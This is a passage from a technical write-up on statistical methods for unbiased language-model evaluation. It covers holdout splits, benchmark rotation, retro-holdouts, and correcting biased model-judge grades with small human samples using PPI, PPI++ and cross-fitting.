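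The guarantee also requires the hidden set to be independent of the initial system and the search, and it covers only the score. If a model related to the candidate wrote the answer keys, REUSE can correctly certify that a new version scores higher on such items even when that version has only learned to match more of the errors in the keys.

### Retiring and rebuilding a test

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues) describes ArxivRoll, a benchmark that replaces all its questions every six months. A program turns passages from new research papers into questions that require models to put sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the next passage. After one round of testing, the researchers publish the questions and mark them as expired, so outsiders can check old results without spoiling future ones.

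No model has to write these questions, although a model may have helped write some of the papers. The tasks are also narrow. Rankings on the three types correlated at 0.61 to 0.76 with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, so the tasks measure something related to general usefulness but can't replace a test of the job itself.

If a benchmark is already public, a team can build a retro-holdout, a new set of questions that matches the old one closely enough to serve as its missing hidden half. Haimes and colleagues required theirs to pass four checks:

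- Models from before the original benchmark's release find both sets equally difficult.
- The questions in both sets are similarly close to one another in meaning.
- A trained classifier can't tell which set a question comes from.
- People can't tell either.

They then tested 20 models on the public questions and the new ones. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. Without the difficulty check, the harder ImageNet photographs would have looked like proof of overfitting. But the check was imprecise here, with an uncertainty of 7 to 8 points for two of the three older models, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

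A retro-holdout would only partly fix a model-written benchmark. People who write new questions to be indistinguishable from the old ones will also copy the model's topics and style. But they would still write their own answer keys, which should remove the largest source of self-bias.

### A plan for 1,000 items

Suppose developer A wants to test successive versions of its model and then compare the best one with a model from developer B. Experts write 400 items without AI help, and models from families A, B and C write 200 each. The team divides each group at random:

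| Use | Experts | Family A | Family B | Family C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Choosing between versions | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| Final audit | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 400 |

Before A starts training, a second expert answers every expert item without seeing the key, then settles any disagreements with the first expert. At three hours per item, the expert items take 1,200 hours, which is probably the largest cost. The team then freezes all the files, publishes their hash and the table above, and moves the hidden items to a computer that A's staff and agents can't reach. Programs grade whatever answers they can, and judges from outside the candidates' model families compare the rest with the frozen key.

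The team compares A's versions only on the 320 selection items that A's family did not write. It uses REUSE with one proposal per round and α at 5%, and allocates half of the permitted error to the test and half to estimating the size of the gain. If two versions differ on 64 of the 320 items, the new one must win 43 of them in the first round, a lead of 7 percentage points. In the sixth round, after two accepted changes, it must win 50, a lead of 11 points. A set of this size can confirm large improvements but will miss most small ones.

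The audit happens once, after A has chosen its final version. The items available depend on the comparison:

| Comparison | Items that count in the audit |
|---|---|
| A's old and new versions | 320, from experts, B and C |
| A's model and B's model | 240, from experts and C |
| Models from A, B, C and other families in one ranking | 160, from experts |

The team should also report results separately for each group of authors. If A's new version improves only on A's items, it has probably moved closer to its family's habits or mistakes. If it improves on all the model-written items but not on the experts', the families may share an error. With 160 expert items, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

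After the audit, the team moves the used items to development and writes new ones in the same proportions. It doesn't use the old audit items to choose the next versions, because the released model may have been chosen partly through luck on those items. Before using the new set, the team runs a few stored models on both sets to measure any difference in difficulty. It also replaces the selection items once the lead that REUSE requires is larger than any improvement the developers expect to make.

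## Correcting model-written scores with a small independent sample

The plan for 1,000 items leaves only 160 expert items for the final audit, too few to detect a difference of a few points. A model can grade thousands more answers cheaply, but its grades may be biased. Evaluators can correct for this bias by having people grade a small random sample of the answers and using it to estimate how far off the model's grades are.

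### The estimator

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general version of this method, known as PPI. For an average score it is

corrected score = average model grade on the large set + average of (human grade − model grade) on the small set

Suppose a model grades 5,000 of a candidate's answers as pass (1) or fail (0), and its grades average 0.80. On 200 other answers from the same candidate, the model's grades average 0.79 and people's grades average 0.70. The corrected score is 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.79) = 0.71.

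To see why this is unbiased, let θ be the average grade that people would give to all of the candidate's answers, and p the average that the model would give. If both sets are random draws from those answers, the large set gives p on average and the small set gives θ − p, so their sum is θ on average. Since p cancels, the size of the model's bias doesn't matter, and the evaluator doesn't need to know whether it comes from favouring the model's relatives or favouring long answers. But the small set must be random, and nobody can have used its human grades to build the judge. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

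With N answers in the large set and n in the small one, the variance is

variance = var(model grade) ÷ N + var(human grade − model grade) ÷ n

Suppose the 9-point gap consists of 13% false passes, which the model passes and people fail, and 4% false fails. The difference between the grades is then −1 for 13% of answers, +1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.17 − 0.09² = 0.162. The standard error is

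√(0.16/5,000 + 0.162/200) = 0.029

The 200 human grades alone would give a standard error of 0.032, so adding 5,000 model grades has helped very little. Even a million model grades would only reduce it to 0.028, because nearly all of the error comes from the small set. If the model wrongly passed 4% of answers and wrongly failed 1%, the standard error with 5,000 model grades would be 0.017. The large set helps only if the model and people agree on most individual answers. A model that wrongly passed 15% of answers and wrongly failed another 15% would have no bias, but using its grades would raise the standard error to 0.039.

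A refinement called PPI++ prevents such a judge from doing harm by giving its grades a weight w:

corrected score = average human grade + w × (model average on the large set − model average on the small set)

With w = 1 this is the first formula, and with w = 0 it ignores the model. The best weight is cov(human grade, model grade) ÷ [(1 + n/N) × var(model grade)], or 0.62 in the main example, which gives a score of 0.706. For the three judges, with 200 human grades and 5,000 model grades:

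| False passes | False fails | Standard error, w = 1 | Standard error, best w | Human grades needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 0.039 | 0.031 | 220 |
| 13% | 4% | 0.029 | 0.027 | 290 |
| 4% | 1% | 0.017 | 0.016 | 780 |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for pass/fail grades, no unbiased method using the same data can be more precise than PPI with the best weight.

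### A separate correction for each candidate

Suppose candidates A and C have true scores of 0.71 and 0.74, but the judge adds 0.09 to A, which is from its own model family, and 0.04 to C. The judge's scores are then 0.80 and 0.78. An evaluator who measures the bias on A's answers and subtracts it from both scores gets 0.71 and 0.69. A still ranks above C, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change the gap between them. Correcting the order requires subtracting C's own bias of 0.04 from its score instead.

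This multiplies the human work. If the answers are open-ended, people have to grade 200 from each candidate, or 2,000 for ten candidates. A new version of a model counts as a new candidate, since training and selection can change how much the judge overrates it. Questions with a single right answer take much less human work, because people can write a key for 200 of them once and a program can compare every candidate's answers with it.

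An older type of correction seems to avoid the cost. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it fails:

corrected score = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

These two rates can differ between candidates, so an evaluator can't measure them on one candidate and reuse them for all the others. A judge that overlooks mistakes by related models has a lower specificity for those models. In the main example, the denominator is 0.51, so dividing by it also roughly doubles any error in the numerator.

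*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much error reuse can cause. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better, but the raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and correcting both candidates with one shared set of rates put it 33 and 22 points behind. The error differed between candidates, but not because of family preference, since the Gemma judge had marked down the model from its own family.

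PPI++ with separate corrections put Gemma 3 ahead by 13 to 15 points, but three of its four 95% intervals missed the true value. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality. Since PPI is unbiased even with a poor judge, an unlucky draw of labelled questions may also have contributed. The four estimates apparently used the same split of the questions, so their errors are not independent.

### Detecting a five-point family advantage

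An evaluator may also want to know whether a judge favours its own family at all. Let v be the variance of (model grade − human grade) for a candidate. For an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of size d at the usual 5% level, the number of human grades needed per candidate is

n = 7.85 × [v(A) + v(C)] ÷ d²

Suppose the judge wrongly passes 13% of A's answers and 8% of C's, and wrongly fails 4% of each. These errors give A a 5-point advantage over C, and their variances are 0.162 for A and 0.118 for C. To detect this advantage reliably, the evaluator needs about 880 human grades per candidate, or 1,760 in total. With 200 per candidate, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting an advantage half as large would take about four times as many grades.

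A more accurate judge makes the same advantage easier to detect. If the judge wrongly passes 6% of A's answers and 1% of C's, and wrongly fails 1% of each, 275 independent grades per candidate are enough. Using the same questions for both candidates also helps, because a judge that misunderstands a question may misgrade both answers. If its errors on the two answers have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier requirement of 880 grades per candidate falls to about 620. Extra model grades hardly help, since we can measure the judge's errors only on answers that also have independent grades.

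An outside judge's grades for the same answers would help rule out the possibility that A's mistakes are simply harder to spot, and would require no new human grades.

### What researchers have saved

Model grades reduce the need for human grades least when the newest models are being tested. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the candidate answers correctly, even unlimited model grades help no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

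Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge catches all 10 mistakes but also fails 10 good answers, so half of the answers it fails are good. Its grades then make each human grade as informative as 1.8 human grades would be without the judge. If the judge instead misses 5 mistakes and fails 5 good answers, each human grade is only as informative as 1.25.

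In the paper's experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the best possible gain was less than twofold, and often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the proof applies to any judge and candidate that meet its condition. Larger gains are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tests PPI on six collections of machine translations with human scores. When far more translations have metric scores than human grades, the share of human grades saved is about the squared correlation between how much better people rate one system's translation than another's and how much better the automatic metric rates it. A correlation of 0.63 therefore saves about 40% of the human grades.

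Without a correction, 95% intervals from one model-based metric contained the true difference between the two systems only about 30% of the time. With PPI, they contained it nearly 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. Scoring the two systems on different texts, rather than the same ones, raised the average variance of the corrected estimates by 11% to 167%, depending on the collection.

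In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the standard PPI test gave too many false positives when the human sample was small. They offer a permutation test as a safer alternative, though it assumes the differences are symmetric around their average. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human grades per condition and provides software that does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15.

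Arawjo also simulated how closely a judge's grades must track human grades to be useful. With a squared correlation of 0.4 between the two, adding the judge made each human grade as useful as about 1.5 human grades alone. Below 0.2, the judge was hardly worth using. At 0.4, adding 300 model grades to 30 human grades is like having 17 more human grades, which may not justify the trouble of building a judge.

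*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI with human or official labels for only 5% of the items in three difficult benchmarks. The intervals contained the true values 89% to 95% of the time. On two of the benchmarks, GPQA and Omni-MATH, the rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.77 and 0.79, so the order of close competitors can remain uncertain even when the intervals are roughly right.

### When the judge has learned from the same grades

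Developers often tune a judge on human grades, and reusing those grades for the correction can make it too small. Suppose a developer tunes a judge on the 200 graded answers until its average on them is 0.71, close to the human average of 0.70. On the 5,000 new answers, the judge still averages 0.78. The correction is now only 1 point, so the corrected score is 0.77 instead of about 0.71.

Cross-fitting avoids this without setting aside part of the human grades:

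1. Divide the 200 answers into five groups of 40.
2. For each group, tune a fresh copy of the judge on the other 160 answers.
3. Have that copy grade the 40 answers it has not seen and the 5,000 answers in the large set.
4. Calculate a corrected score for each copy and average the five.

No human grade influences the judge whose error it helps to measure, as in a leave-one-out estimator. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) points out that this method uses every label for both tuning and correction, while a simple split uses each label for only one. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) proves that the estimate remains exactly unbiased under its sampling assumptions. Answers to the same question should go in the same group, for the same reason that economists leave out all of a firm's patent applications together.

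Cross-fitting works only if the developer can repeat the tuning from scratch. A person who has read all 200 answers and rewritten the judge's instructions can't redo that work as if they had never seen 40 of them. Arawjo counts even informal changes of this kind as cheating and advises tuning the judge on entirely separate data.

### Measuring the errors that judges share

Human grades can also be used to measure how often two judges make the same mistake. Suppose people fail 60 of the 200 answers. One judge wrongly passes 26 of these, another wrongly passes 20, and both wrongly pass 16. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly pass only about 9 (26 × 20 ÷ 60). A panel that requires both judges to pass an answer would therefore let through 27% of the bad answers, rather than the 14% expected if errors were independent.

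To estimate λ, the fraction of a development judge's bias that an auditor shares, we need the true gain, so people have to grade answers from both the old and the new version. But 200 human grades per version are too few, because with the judge from the main example, the estimate of the true gain has a standard error of about 4 points. In the earlier case, the development judge measured a gain of 9, the auditor measured 5, and the true gain was 1. An error of up to 4 points in that true gain would put λ anywhere from 0 to 0.67.

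A bias shared by all the judges is easier to correct than to break down into its parts. Arawjo had six models from six providers score 860 essays that US students learning English had written on four topics. Trained raters had found almost no difference between the topics, but the models' average scores differed significantly (p = 0.0002). The panel overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated essays about distance learning by 0.06. Leaving out any one model family would probably not have revealed this bias.

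The panel had seemed reliable because its weighted agreement with the raters was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". With 30 human scores per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of the essays with human scores, it wrongly found a difference 5% of the time, as a sound test should. The human scores alone would also have protected the researcher from a false finding. Adding the panel's scores increased precision by as much as having 47 human scores per topic instead of 30.

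### Errors that the correction leaves in place

PPI estimates the average grade that people would give, so it keeps any bias in their grades. If graders randomly fail 5% of good answers and pass 5% of bad ones, a true score of 0.90 becomes 0.86 and a true score of 0.80 becomes 0.77. Like the errors in an exogenous answer key, these mistakes narrow the gap between the scores without reversing their order.

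Human grades that depend on a model's grades are more dangerous. Suppose the graders in the main example see the judge's verdicts and adopt them in a third of the disagreements. Their average grade rises from 0.70 to 0.73, the measured bias falls from 9 points to 6, and the corrected score becomes 0.74 instead of 0.71. The standard error also falls, from 0.029 to 0.024, because the graders now agree with the judge more often, so the corrected score looks more precise even though it is less accurate. Graders should therefore not see the model's verdicts or use another model to help them decide.

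Sometimes a model supplies the reference grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, used reference scores for 54 folders of code. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 scored the other 39. All the agents and judges came from one model family. The paper acknowledges both limitations. Only the 15 expert scores would count as independent in a correction, and 15 is the minimum that Arawjo's software accepts.

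People who apply a model-written rubric can correct the judge's mistakes in using it, but not the rubric's omissions. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, even a strong panel preferred the trained model when grading with the rubric and the original model when grading without it. The rubric could mislead human graders in the same way, so at least some of them should judge the answers without the candidate's rubric.

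PPI cannot correct for a biased choice of questions, because the small set is a random sample of the same test. If a model wrote questions on topics it handles well, its answers will be good and careful graders will rate them highly. PPI then accurately estimates the model's score on a test that favours it. Having people grade all 5,000 answers would not change that, but a smaller set of questions from independent authors could.
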